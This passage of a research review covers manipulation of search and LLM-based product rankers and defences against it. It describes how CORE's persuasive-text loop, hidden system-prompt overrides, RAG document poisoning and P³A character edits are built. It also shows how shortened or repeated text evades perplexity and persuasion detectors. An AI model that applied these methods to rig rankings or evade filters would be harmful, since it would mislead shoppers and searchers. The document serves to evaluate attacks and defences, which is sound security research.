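Zhou and colleagues prefer τ to a success rate because the order the attacker wants may be impossible. The ranker represents every picture as a point and sorts products by their distance from the query. If three products lie on a straight line, no query can be farthest from the middle one, so no attack can rank it last of the three. The attacker can still try to get as many pairs as possible in the right order.

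Plain τ requires all *k* products to be visible. For cut-off results, Zhou and colleagues define the short-range ranking correlation:

$$\tau_S=\frac{1}{k(k-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}s,\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1&\text{both products visible, in the wanted order}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A missing product therefore makes each of its pairs count as discordant. Suppose the attacker wants the order C, A, B:

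| Visible products, in order | C before A | C before B | A before B | τ<sub>S</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.33 |
| C, A (B missing) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C (A and B missing) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the fourth row, B must be below the visible results, so the three products are in the wanted order and τ on the full list would be 1. The short-range version, τ<sub>S</sub>, is −0.33 because the attacker also wants customers to see all three products. A low τ<sub>S</sub> can therefore mean either that the order is wrong or that products are missing from the visible results.

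Achieving a high correlation conflicts with keeping the products near the top of the results. In a laboratory test on product photos with full access to the model, Zhou and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.93 for five products when they ignored visibility, but the products ranked around 975th on average. When the attack also tried to keep them near the top, their average rank was about 6 and the correlation fell to 0.45.

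On the live service, the attack made small random changes to the picture and used the resulting values of τ<sub>S</sub> to estimate which further changes would help. In one demonstration, it changed the order of the top five products from A, B, C, D, E to A, E, D, C, B. This took 200 queries and about 170 seconds, and no colour value changed by more than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Larger changes were counterproductive because, at up to 16 steps, almost all the selected products dropped out of the results.

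Zhou and colleagues then ran many attacks, each with a randomly chosen target order and 100 queries. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, which required changes of up to eight steps.

| Service | Products to reorder | Attacks | Average τ<sub>S</sub> | Pairs visible and in the wanted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 59% |
| JD SnapShop | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 52% |
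| Bing | 5 | 105 | 0.452 | 73% |
| Bing | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | 58% |
| Bing | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | 50% |

Because the wanted orders were random, an unedited picture would score 0 on average, with half of the pairs in the wanted order. The attack therefore worked fairly well for five products, weakly for ten and hardly at all for 25. Scores also varied widely between individual attacks, from −0.51 to 0.82 for ten JD products.

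The averages may hide some successful reordering. If two of 25 products disappear and the rest are in random order, the expected τ<sub>S</sub> is −0.16, so Bing's value near zero could reflect partly successful reordering offset by lost products.

The attack also could not reorder products with tied scores. For a picture of a machine-learning textbook, JD gave the same score to every product from place 22 to place 50. Testing was slow because JD allowed 500 queries per user per day. At that rate, the 200 attacks on ten products would have taken a single account 40 days.

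### CORE and the saved Amazon results

Shopping assistants built on language models also rank a list of products they receive from a search engine. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that the best of the three versions of their CORE attack raised the last of ten products to first place in 80.3% of cases, to the top three in 86.6% and to the top five in 91.4%.

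One version adds a string of characters that the attacker optimises on a small open model. This model isn't trained to imitate the target, but its prompt includes a few examples of the target's inputs and rankings to copy. The other two add readable text, which the attacker develops in a loop:

1. A language model drafts an argument for the ranking that the attacker wants.
2. The attacker adds the draft to the target product's text and asks the model under attack to rank the products again.
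3. A language model compares the new ranking with the wanted one, using a similarity score for rankings, and revises the draft.
4. The loop ends when the similarity exceeds 0.7 or the rounds run out.

The reasoning version reads like a shopper comparing the options, and the review version reads like a buyer's account of a past purchase. Both put the target first in roughly 80% of cases or more for most models and product categories, compared with about a third for the optimised strings. The strings are also easy to spot because their perplexity was between 1,000 and 2,000, compared with about 30 for the ordinary product text. The reviews' perplexity stayed close to that of the ordinary text.

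These tests used real products and models, but with saved search results. Jin and colleagues sent queries for 3,000 products to Amazon's search page and saved the ten results for each. They then inserted the attack text into the saved descriptions and passed these to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 through the developers' APIs. The edited product stayed among the ten candidates regardless of how its new text would have affected Amazon's own ranking. A real seller would have to publish the text, wait for the search engine to index it, and still have the product retrieved.

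The baseline is a second weakness. Jin and colleagues report a 0.0% success rate without the attack for every model and category, but their baseline is the original Amazon order, in which the last of ten products cannot be in the top five. A better control would have each model rank the unedited descriptions and count how often the last product reaches the top five anyway. Jin and colleagues argue that the models mostly keep the order they receive, which would make this rate low, but it is unlikely to be exactly zero for all four models.

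Luck may also have raised the 80.3% success rate. Jin and colleagues used the models' default settings, under which answers usually vary from run to run, and the loop stops as soon as one run comes close enough to the target order. If the reported rank comes from that same run, a fresh run would probably give a somewhat lower success rate. The 80.3% is also weak evidence about current assistants, since the models tested were released in 2024 and 2025.

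### From the first search to the recommendation

An attack on a complete system has to pass several stages. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin and colleagues tested attacks on a pipeline they built. A first search fetches ten products from an Amazon collection, and Qwen3-8B reranks them as a list. Qwen3-8B then receives the top five in a second prompt and recommends three. The attack succeeds if the edited product is one of the three.

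The first experiment used a fixed set of ten candidates, as earlier studies had, and edited the product in tenth place. Adding the reranker raised the average success rate of seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points, because the reranker moved the edited product up before the answering model received the list. Passing only the top five products to the answering model then lowered the average by 4.6 points. The success rate of TAP, an attack that uses a language model to refine an injected prompt, fell by 17.0 points at this step, because TAP often raised the product only to between sixth and ninth place, or left it in tenth.

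Yin and colleagues then put the edited products back into the collection and ran the whole search again. The table shows the percentage of targets that passed each stage, averaged over a word-matching search and one that compares numerical representations. On the clean list, every target ranked tenth after reranking.

| Attack | Recommended, candidates fixed | Retrieved in full pipeline | In reranker's top five | Recommended, full pipeline |
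|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 49.5 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 |
| CORE, review | 55.0 | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 |
| TAP | 56.8 | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Fixed instruction | 43.5 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| RAF and two similar attacks, average | 1.8 | 74.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The first search hindered the fixed instruction, taken from Qian and colleagues, more than the other attacks. The instruction is the same for every product and unrelated to the query, so adding it weakens the match between product and query. About 40% of the edited products no longer reached the reranker. An attack that looks strong on a fixed candidate list can therefore fail because the edit makes the document harder to find.

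The reasoning version of CORE did slightly better in the full pipeline than with fixed candidates. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which helps in the first search much as keyword stuffing does.

CORE's success rate in this pipeline was still far below the 86.6% that Jin and colleagues report for the top three. Retrieval explains little of the gap, because the success rate was only about 50 to 55% even with the candidates fixed. The rest must come from other differences between the experiments, such as the model, the products and the steps between the search results and the answer.

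A product's position in the input also affected the two language-model stages differently. When Yin and colleagues moved a product containing the fixed instruction from sixth to tenth place, the reranker put it in its top three about 35 percentage points more often. When the answering model received the ten products directly, the same move made it recommend the product 2 to 6 percentage points less often. So an attack's success rate depends partly on where the first search places the document.

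This pipeline is more realistic than a fixed list, but it isn't a commercial service. It uses one small model for both reranking and answering, and the only product information it uses is titles and short descriptions. A shop can also use ratings and past sales, which are harder for a seller to change by editing text.

### Poisoned documents and a different reranker

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that reranking hindered attackers in a question-answering system, whereas it had helped them in the product pipeline. For each question, the attacker adds five documents that support a chosen false answer. The first search fetches 100 documents, and the language model answers from five of them. The attack succeeds if the false answer appears in the model's first sentence.

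The next table covers 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Llama-3-8B answers the questions, and the reranker is MiniLM, fine-tuned on ordinary documents. The last column comes from Yang and colleagues' retrieval score. They add five documents and the reranker passes five to Llama, so the score equals the share of those five places that the attacker's documents fill.

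| Attack | Success without reranker (%) | Success with MiniLM (%) | Attacker's documents among the five, with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| CorruptRAG-AS (calls the true answer outdated) | 85.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| PoisonedRAG (question followed by a false passage) | 72.6 | 34.8 | 1.2 |
| P²A | 91.8 | 63.0 | 2.8 |
| P³A | 82.2 | 72.2 | 4.2 |

The type of reranker probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Qwen3-8B can follow an instruction in a product description. MiniLM only outputs a relevance score, and an injected command adds little to a document's relevance.

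The drop from 67.2% to 2.4% reflects the combined effect of the MiniLM reranker, its fine-tuning and an extra step before reranking. Many of the older attacks put the target question into the poisoned document, which Tamber and Lin had found effective against MiniLM. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by adding the question to every candidate. A system that only added an off-the-shelf reranker might therefore gain much less.

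Their own attacks, P²A and P³A, adapt to the reranker. For P²A, GPT-4o writes a paragraph that states the false answer in its first sentence, sounds like an encyclopedia, adds plausible context and stays on the question. The attacker needs no access to the system's models. P³A then uses the reranker's internals to alter a few characters:

1. It inserts a space at each possible position in turn and finds where this raises the document's score most.
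2. It tries other insertions and substitutions at those positions and keeps the most promising versions.
3. It combines changes until the score reaches a set target or stops improving.

On Natural Questions, about five character edits, or 1.3% of the text, raised the average number of places held by the attacker from 2.8 to 4.2 and the success rate from 63.0% to 72.2%. A single P³A document, instead of five, still succeeded for 58.6% of these questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions.

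Kendall's τ would not reflect any of this, because the attacks only add documents and MiniLM scores each one separately, so the existing documents keep their relative order. The number of attacker documents among the five is much more informative, because the answering model receives only those five.

### Reports from public AI search

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reports that companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google. AI search tools also draw on forums where anyone can post, so the companies didn't need to edit their own pages.

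Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes a live experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. The invented concept was probably the easiest case because no other page discussed it, so the planted text had almost no competition in the first search.

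Outsiders can try to influence AI search and sometimes succeed. Both reports are better evidence of this than a simulated pipeline because they concern real services. But they are poor evidence of how often it happens, since campaigns that fail or go unnoticed are unlikely to make the news, and one can't tell from the number of spam posts how many answers they changed.

Researchers also can't calculate a full-list τ from such cases. A citation shows that a page reached the answering model, but not where the page ranked, what it displaced, or whether the tool would have cited it without the manipulation. Researchers could estimate how common manipulation is by randomly sampling ordinary queries and checking the cited pages for planted text, but they would miss any that reads like an honest recommendation.

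## What trials of defences have found

A search operator can train the ranker to ignore small edits, remove suspicious documents before ranking, rearrange the results, or instruct a language-model ranker to report listings that look dishonest. These defences offer no guarantees, unlike the certificates from randomised smoothing. A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail once attackers know how it works, so security researchers also test it with adaptive attacks, which they design to defeat that particular defence.

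### Training on attacked documents

In adversarial training, developers attack some of the training documents and teach the ranker to give them the same scores as before the attack. This usually makes rankings somewhat less accurate. To reduce this loss of accuracy, *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PIAT, which treats relevance and stability as separate goals.

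A ranker's errors under attack can be divided into two parts. The natural ranking error covers documents in the wrong place before anyone edits them. The boundary ranking error covers documents in the right place that a permitted edit could move. Ordinary training reduces only the natural error, so an accurate ranker can still be easy to manipulate.

Training directly against the boundary error would require the correct place of every document, which nobody knows. Liu and colleagues prove that this error can't exceed the share of documents that some permitted edit could move, whether or not they started in the right place. Estimating that share takes no human labels. PIAT therefore minimises

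$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{nat}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

The first term penalises the ranker when a relevant passage doesn't score clearly above irrelevant ones. The second penalises it when attacked documents disturb its own clean list, and λ sets the balance. In one version, the second term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=-\log\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{s_n}}$$

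where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score, after the attack, of the document that was in place *j* on the clean list. Suppose A, B and C have clean scores of 3, 2 and 1, which gives a loss of 0.72. If an edit raises C to 1.5, the loss is 0.94, although the order hasn't changed. If the edit raises C to 4, above both rivals, the loss is 3.53. The ranker thus learns to resist a rise in score even before it changes the ranking.

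Two versions of the penalty, ListMLE and ListNet, compare whole orders. A third compares the distribution of scores before and after the attack. Liu and colleagues point out that this distribution may change little when one document jumps from last place to first and the others each drop one place, so the penalty may be too mild. Kendall's tau has the same weakness when it is used to measure single-document attacks.

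The training data came from 100,000 queries, with ten passages per query attacked by PRADA's word-substitution method. For the test, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 other MS MARCO queries and attacked nine of the 100 passages in each list at once. These are the results for BERT with λ at 0.5:

| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Targets that rose (%) | LSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1 | 32.3 |
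| Random synonyms added | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1 | 15.6 |
| PIAT, score distribution | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2 | 9.4 |
| PIAT, ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1 | 7.2 |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3 | 7.9 |

Location square deviation (LSD) measures how far documents move between the clean and attacked lists. Few trials of defences use a whole-list measure like this. Editing nine of 100 documents could lower τ to as little as 0.65, so a whole-list measure can show some of the damage. But in this experiment LSD added little information beyond the success rate, because the two measures put all seven training methods, including CertDR, in the same order for each of the three neural rankers tested.

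PIAT slightly improved relevance on clean lists, measured by MRR@10, compared with standard training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the additional unlabelled documents it learns from. Setting λ very high made the ranker much easier to attack for little gain in relevance, while setting it very low noticeably reduced relevance and hardly improved resistance.

The attacker could adapt only to a limited degree. PRADA tests its substitutions on the victim model, and the paper mentions reusing attack texts from another model only for BM25, so the neural rankers probably each faced attack texts generated against them. But PIAT had trained on the same kind of attack, and Liu and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues likewise rates adversarial training among the most effective defences against specific attacks already seen.

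*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested how well adversarial training carries over to other attacks. For each of five kinds of training examples, it correlated the strength of the training with the model's robustness. When rerankers faced word swaps proposed by a masked language model, the Spearman correlation was 0.53 for training on simple edits, 0.27 and 0.23 for two methods that use the model's internals to find damaging changes, 0.03 for injected text and 0.00 for paraphrases. More training on injected text or paraphrases therefore did practically nothing against word swaps. The coefficient doesn't measure how much protection the better methods gave.

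This study also defines success more strictly than the PIAT study, which counted any rise in rank. Here, a word-swap attack succeeded only if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place among the 100 candidates. This study scores robustness by success rates of this kind and does not use a measure of the whole list.

### Filtering by fluency and spam signals

A filter can discard suspicious documents before they reach the ranker, leaving the ranker itself unchanged. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of about 164,000 MS MARCO passages attacked with PRADA, PAT and IDEM, keeping only passages whose rank the attack had raised. They tested detectors for keyword spam, high perplexity and poor grammar, none of which needs examples of attacks. They also trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, to tell attacked passages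 from originals.

The researchers first tested the detectors on equal numbers of attacked and original passages, so guessing would be right half the time. They then applied the detectors to lists of up to 1,000 candidates, with at most three attacked passages in each, and measured the ranking that remained.

| Detector | Accuracy on equal numbers (%) | MRR@10 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean list | – | 0.392 |
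| None, attacked list | – | 0.360 |
| Spam score | 59.2 | 0.122 |
| Perplexity | 61.4 | 0.273 |
| Grammar | 73.1 | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 98.0 | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 99.4 | 0.345 |

The first three filters did more harm than the attacks. The perplexity filter wrongly discarded about 26% of the original passages, or about 260 in a list of 1,000, to catch one or two attacked passages, and it discarded an average of 0.31 relevant passages per query. When Chen and colleagues tuned the three thresholds to protect MRR instead, the filters let almost everything through.

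The most accurate detector was not the best filter. Attackers make passages look relevant to the query, so a classifier given both texts can learn to treat relevance as a sign of manipulation. RoBERTa discarded 0.13 relevant passages per query when given the query and passage, and 0.02 when given only the passage.

The trained detectors also failed against attacks absent from their training data. A RoBERTa detector that was trained only on PRADA and wasn't given the query caught 99.8% of PRADA's passages, 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. Chen and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the detectors, but these figures suggest that an attacker could evade detection by switching to another published method. The researchers report accuracy and MRR but don't measure how far the filtered list differs from the clean one.

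Perplexity filters have also performed poorly against newer attacks on question-answering systems. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found an AUC of 0.548 on the Natural Questions dataset. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On a collection of financial texts, the attacked documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter that flags high perplexity missed them all.

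*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a perplexity filter against an attacker who adapted to it. The malicious documents at first had higher perplexity than clean ones, but repeating the malicious text within each document lowered its perplexity enough to evade detection entirely. Repeated text is easy for a language model to predict, even if the first copy was strange.

### Detecting text that argues

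The reasoning and review versions of the CORE attack are fluent and contain no obvious command. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look instead for the way such texts argue. A language model scores every listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices:

- appeals to authority, such as stacked certifications
- social proof, such as "everyone buys this"
- scarcity or urgency
- comparisons that disparage rivals
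- a narrative that guides the reader to a verdict

The prompt also describes ordinary uses of each device, such as a single safety certificate, that should score low. If *s<sub>j</sub>* are the five scores and *m* is the highest of them, the combined score is

$$S=\max\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j s_j,\;b(m)\Bigr),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ if } m\ge 0.65,\ \text{otherwise }0$$

The weights *w<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1, and the system flags a listing when *S* reaches 0.55. One device at 0.8 gives 0.59 even if the other four score zero, so the listing is flagged. Three devices at 0.7 and two at zero give 0.53, so that listing passes. Two simpler checks look for garbled strings and for exaggerated relevance. The ranker orders the listings as usual, and the system then moves the flagged ones to the bottom.

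Yu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,152 CORE attacks, each targeting the last of about ten products or web passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the candidates and judged the persuasion. Yu and colleagues also ran the control missing from the original CORE experiments and found that 16.5% of the unedited targets were already in the top three.

| | Reasoning attacks | Review attacks |
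|---|---|---|
| Targets in top three, attacked (%) | 47.0 | 66.7 |
| Targets in top three, attacked and defended (%) | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Attacks detected (%) | 89.6 | 96.2 |
| Detected among products (%) | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Detected among web passages (%) | 50.0 | 77.1 |

The overall detection rates depend on the mix of products and web passages. Five-sixths of the attacks were on products. If half had been on web passages, with the same detection rates for each type of material, the overall rates would have been about 74% for reasoning attacks and 89% for review attacks.

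The system wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. In a smaller test with 120 product queries, it pushed 6 of 1,078 honest products out of the top three, compared with 43 when every listing was paraphrased before ranking and 48 when every description was cut to 500 characters. A false-positive rate of 1.2% is still high for a large shop where few sellers cheat. If one listing in a hundred were manipulated, more than half of the flagged listings would be honest.

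Yu and colleagues report how many places honest listings moved on average (0.14 in the smaller test), but do not report a rank correlation. The ranker reads the manipulated text before the system demotes it, and CORE's reviews criticise named rivals, so a rival could lose places even though the attacker ends up last. Detection rates would miss this harm, but computing τ without the target document and comparing it with clean reruns would show whether it occurs. Removing flagged listings before ranking would prevent it.

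CORE's texts are so long that a simple length limit caught 87.2% of reasoning attacks and 80.2% of review attacks, with 1.1% false positives. In the first adaptive test, Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the attacks until the edited listings were no longer than honest ones. This made the length limit useless but also weakened the attacks, which reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length. SCI-Defense reduced this rate only to between 15% and 19%, so most of the shortened attacks that still worked got past it. A looser threshold, which flagged 2.5% of honest texts in the main test, cut the success of one shortened version from 17.5% to 5.4%.

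Attacks that contain no argument can also get past the system. It caught all 240 texts with invented endorsements or claims of popularity, but only one of 120 that listed every conceivable use for the product. Listing uses improved the target's rank for 17.5% of queries. Text that combined several devices in mild form escaped detection in 74% of cases. It moved only six of 120 targets into the top three from below, and the system blocked none of the six. Yu and colleagues leave a fully adaptive attack, by someone who knows the scoring rules, to future work. Based on the formula, such an attacker could try keeping every device at 0.7 or below, but text that mild may not affect the ranking.

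### Reordering by agreement among documents

An attacked document must resemble the query to be retrieved, but it may have little in common with the genuine documents retrieved alongside it. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this difference to protect question-answering systems. Their method links similar documents and lets each one pass part of its score to those it resembles, much as PageRank does with links between web pages. In the strongest version, the weight of the link between documents *i* and *j* is

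$$w_{ij}=\max\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,q)+\mathrm{sim}(j,q)],\;0\bigr)$$

where *q* is the query and α, set to 0.4, penalises documents that resemble the query too closely. In their data, genuine documents had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another and 0.35 to attacked ones. Suppose genuine documents have a similarity of 0.6 to the query and the attacked one has 0.9. Two genuine documents then get a link of 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.34. For a genuine and an attacked document, the result is 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.25, which becomes zero, so the attacked document receives no support.

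GRADA then repeatedly passes scores between linked documents until the scores stop changing. If nine genuine documents are equally linked and one attacked document is isolated, each genuine document ends with a score of 0.1 and the attacked one with 0.015. GRADA retrieves ten documents, scores them this way, and passes the best five to the answering model.

Zheng and colleagues inserted one attacked document for each question and counted an attack as successful if the response contained the false answer or other planted text. The table gives percentages for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, without GRADA and with its strongest version. The Phantom attack takes effect only when a question contains a chosen trigger.

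| | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG succeeds | 55.7 → 3.0 | 46.5 → 8.5 | 59.0 → 10.0 |
| Prompt injection succeeds | 98.0 → 2.0 | 88.0 → 1.0 | 100.0 → 27.0 |
| Phantom succeeds | 88.7 → 0.0 | 67.7 → 0.0 | 99.0 → 23.0 |
| Correct answers, no attack | 58.6 → 62.0 | 76.0 → 75.3 | 64.3 → 50.0 |

GRADA reduces accuracy on clean data mainly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Those documents may have little in common, so GRADA can discard evidence needed for the answer. A milder version, based only on the distance between document embeddings, kept clean accuracy on HotpotQA at 64.0%, but PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 48.6% of cases.

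Zheng and colleagues report attack success and exact matches with the correct answer. Neither measures how much GRADA reorders an unattacked list, although the order evidently matters. In one test on MS MARCO, reordering the same five documents lowered attack success to 21%. Retrieving extra documents and keeping only the best five lowered it to 10%.

None of the four attacks in the main experiments was designed to defeat GRADA. An attacker could copy passages from genuine documents to gain links, or add several documents that support one another. Zheng and colleagues inserted only one document because near-duplicates could be merged beforehand. They acknowledge that GRADA assumes attacked documents are a minority and weakens as their number grows. Five attacked documents, the number Yang and colleagues used against MiniLM, would fill half of GRADA's ten places.

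*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests a simpler form of reordering, a MiniLM reranker, as a defence against an adaptive attacker. The attacker adds the reranker's scores to the objective used to optimise the attack text.

| Defence and attacker | Hit rate in top ten (%) | Attack succeeds in the answer (%) | Time to write the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.6 | 57.5 | 15 minutes |
| Reranker, unchanged attack | 73.2 | 46.8 | 15 minutes |
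| Reranker, adaptive attack | 79.4 | 51.2 | 42 minutes |

The reranker seemed to reduce the hit rate by 11.4 percentage points against the unchanged attack, but the reduction was only 5.2 points against the adaptive attack. Adapting took the attacker nearly three times as long and made the text slightly less fluent. When the first search also combined methods, adapting helped less, raising the hit rate from 67.3% to 71.6%.

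### Asking the ranker to flag suspect listings

The simplest of these defences is an extra instruction in the ranking prompt. *E-GEO* instructed each language-model ranker to put listings with misleading, manipulative or unrealistic claims near the end and name them in a separate list of questionable products. The prompt-injection test described earlier used the same instruction, so the resistance of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini in that test may be due as much to the instruction as to their training.

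The robustness analysis covers 14 fixed ways of rewriting a listing dishonestly, with 200 test queries for each ranker. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of rewritten listings that the ranker flagged, then the average change in rank, where a positive number means a rise.

| Rewrite | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden override of the system prompt | 99.5 / −3.75 | 100.0 / −3.93 | 100.0 / −3.72 | 76.8 / +2.46 | 21.0 / +3.40 |
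| Invented statistics | 97.5 / −3.27 | 100.0 / −1.61 | 97.4 / −2.22 | 62.9 / +1.70 | 59.5 / +1.75 |
| Hints that rivals are inferior | 25.3 / +0.29 | 89.0 / −1.54 | 74.6 / −0.51 | 52.5 / +0.12 | 33.5 / +1.47 |
| Style that language models prefer | 9.7 / +0.41 | 17.5 / +0.49 | 3.1 / +0.73 | 10.7 / +0.95 | 15.0 / +1.01 |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini caught the crude methods almost every time. DeepSeek flagged most of the hidden overrides, yet the listings containing them still rose by an average of 2.46 places. If only the unflagged 23.2% had risen, they would have had to climb more than ten places on average, which is impossible in a list of ten. DeepSeek must therefore have raised some listings that it also flagged, so a flag rate alone is poor evidence that the defence works.

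*E-GEO* also includes an adaptive attack, in which a language model repeatedly revised the instructions for rewriting listings, aiming to make them rank well without being flagged. It received feedback from GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama, but never from GPT-5 or Claude. One attack began with extreme superlatives, which all five rankers flagged every time. After six rounds of revision, they flagged between 0% and 7.1% of its listings. With GPT-5, the average change in rank went from −4.14 to +0.52.

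The revised instructions asked for a neutral tone and no exaggeration, and *E-GEO* concludes that under this defence sellers gain by improving their content. The final gains support that view, since no ranker raised the listings by as much as one place on average. But a false specification in a neutral tone could still satisfy a ranker that has only the seller's text. Volunteers rated 100 rewrites 91.1 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listings, but those rewrites came from the ordinary optimisation, not from the attack designed to avoid flags.

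This defence may also harm honest sellers. As a non-adversarial control, *E-GEO* started one optimisation from an instruction to write in a confident, assertive tone. Before any revision, the rankers flagged between 33.0% and 55.5% of those listings, and the average listing lost between 0.65 and 2.06 places. The analysis reports only flag rates and the target's change in rank, so it doesn't show whether the warning also changed the order of the other nine products.

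## Why robustness scores from different models are hard to compare

Suppose one study tests defence X and another tests defence Y, each on a ranker that scores documents separately. Under X, the target document rises from 80th to 20th place in a list of 100, passing 60 documents. Under Y, it rises from 10th to 7th in a list of ten, passing three. The Kendall distances are

$$\mathrm{KT}_X=\frac{60}{4950}=0.012,\qquad \mathrm{KT}_Y=\frac{3}{45}=0.067$$

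By this measure Y did more than five times worse, although its target moved only 3 places and X's moved 60. Other measures disagree about which defence held up better:

| Measure | X | Y | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT | 0.012 | 0.067 | X |
| Rank boost | 60 | 3 | Y |
| Rank boost divided by the longest possible move | 0.61 | 0.33 | Y |
| RBO (*p* = 0.7) | 1.000 | 0.990 | X |

All of these values are correct. A document rose much further in X's ranking, but someone who reads only the first ten results would see no change. The rise in Y's ranking was shorter, but it changed four of those ten places.

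### The measures in use

The survey of robust retrieval by Liu and colleagues, which appeared in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in November 2025, lists the measures that researchers use in adversarial tests:

| Object of the test | Measures |
|---|---|
| Attack | Success rate, average rank boost, share of targets that reach the top *K*, normalised ranking shift |
| Trained or certified defence | MRR on clean lists, MRR on attacked lists, attack success rate, location square deviation |
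| Detector of attacked documents | Accuracy, number of discarded documents that ranked above the relevant one, number of relevant documents discarded |

The survey also includes checks on whether the edited text looks natural, such as spam detection, perplexity and human ratings. It doesn't include Kendall's tau. Location square deviation is its only measure that compares whole lists, probably because the survey defines robustness by the quality of the top *K* results.

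Some studies define robustness differently. *Towards Robustness Analysis of E-Commerce Ranking System* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of a large online retailer, defines it as consistency between queries with the same meaning. For example, "purple dress for women" and "women purple dress" shared none of their top three products. This kind of score compares queries without any edits to the product pages, so it doesn't measure resistance to document manipulation.

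### List length, starting place and number of edits

Swapping two neighbours gives a τ of 0.67 in a list of four, as Wang and colleagues note, but 0.9996 in a list of 100. For attacks on a single document, dividing KT by its ceiling of 2/*n* corrects for length:

$$\frac{2m/\bigl(n(n-1)\bigr)}{2/n}=\frac{m}{n-1}$$

Here *m* is the number of places the target moved. The result, shown in the third row of the table comparing X and Y, puts lists of different lengths on one scale but doesn't show where in the list the move happened.

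The survey's normalised ranking shift instead divides the rise by the target's starting place, which gives 75% for X and 30% for Y. A rise from 100th to 50th scores 50%, as does a rise from second to first. A target that starts second cannot score more than 50%, so studies that choose targets from different parts of the list have different maximum scores.

A document's starting rank can also produce an apparent success without any attack. In experiments on input order, Zhang and colleagues counted how often at least one of 50 orders put the target film in the top five. Input order cannot affect a scorer that reads each film separately, yet the rate for such a scorer was 15.7% because those films were already in the top five. When the researchers counted only films whose average rank was outside the top five, the rate was zero.

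According to Liu and colleagues, studies generally attack no more than 10% of the documents. Even that range is wide for a whole-list measure such as KT. In a list of 100 documents, the maximum KT rises from 0.02 when one document is edited to 0.19 when ten are.

The average rank boost over a whole list is always zero, because every place one document gains is a place another loses. If ten sellers all edit their listings and the order reverses completely, KT is 1 but the average rank boost is 0.

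### Edit size and the gaps between scores

Adding a 20-word sentence lengthens a 56-word passage by more than a third, but a 1,129-word web page by less than 2%. According to Yin and colleagues, this may be why prompt injection succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose entries average 49.7 words. A ranker tested on short product descriptions may therefore look less robust than one tested on web pages.

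Two tests that add the same number of words can still differ in difficulty. In the experiments by Bigdeli and colleagues, IDEM and an older attack called Brittle-BERT each added about 12 tokens to the same mid-ranked passages. Against MiniLM, IDEM brought 32.1% of them into the top ten and Brittle-BERT only 12.9%. If two studies had each used one of these attacks on a different ranker, readers could have mistaken the gap between the attacks for a gap between the rankers. In *E-GEO*, the length added to a product description had almost no correlation with its gain in rank.

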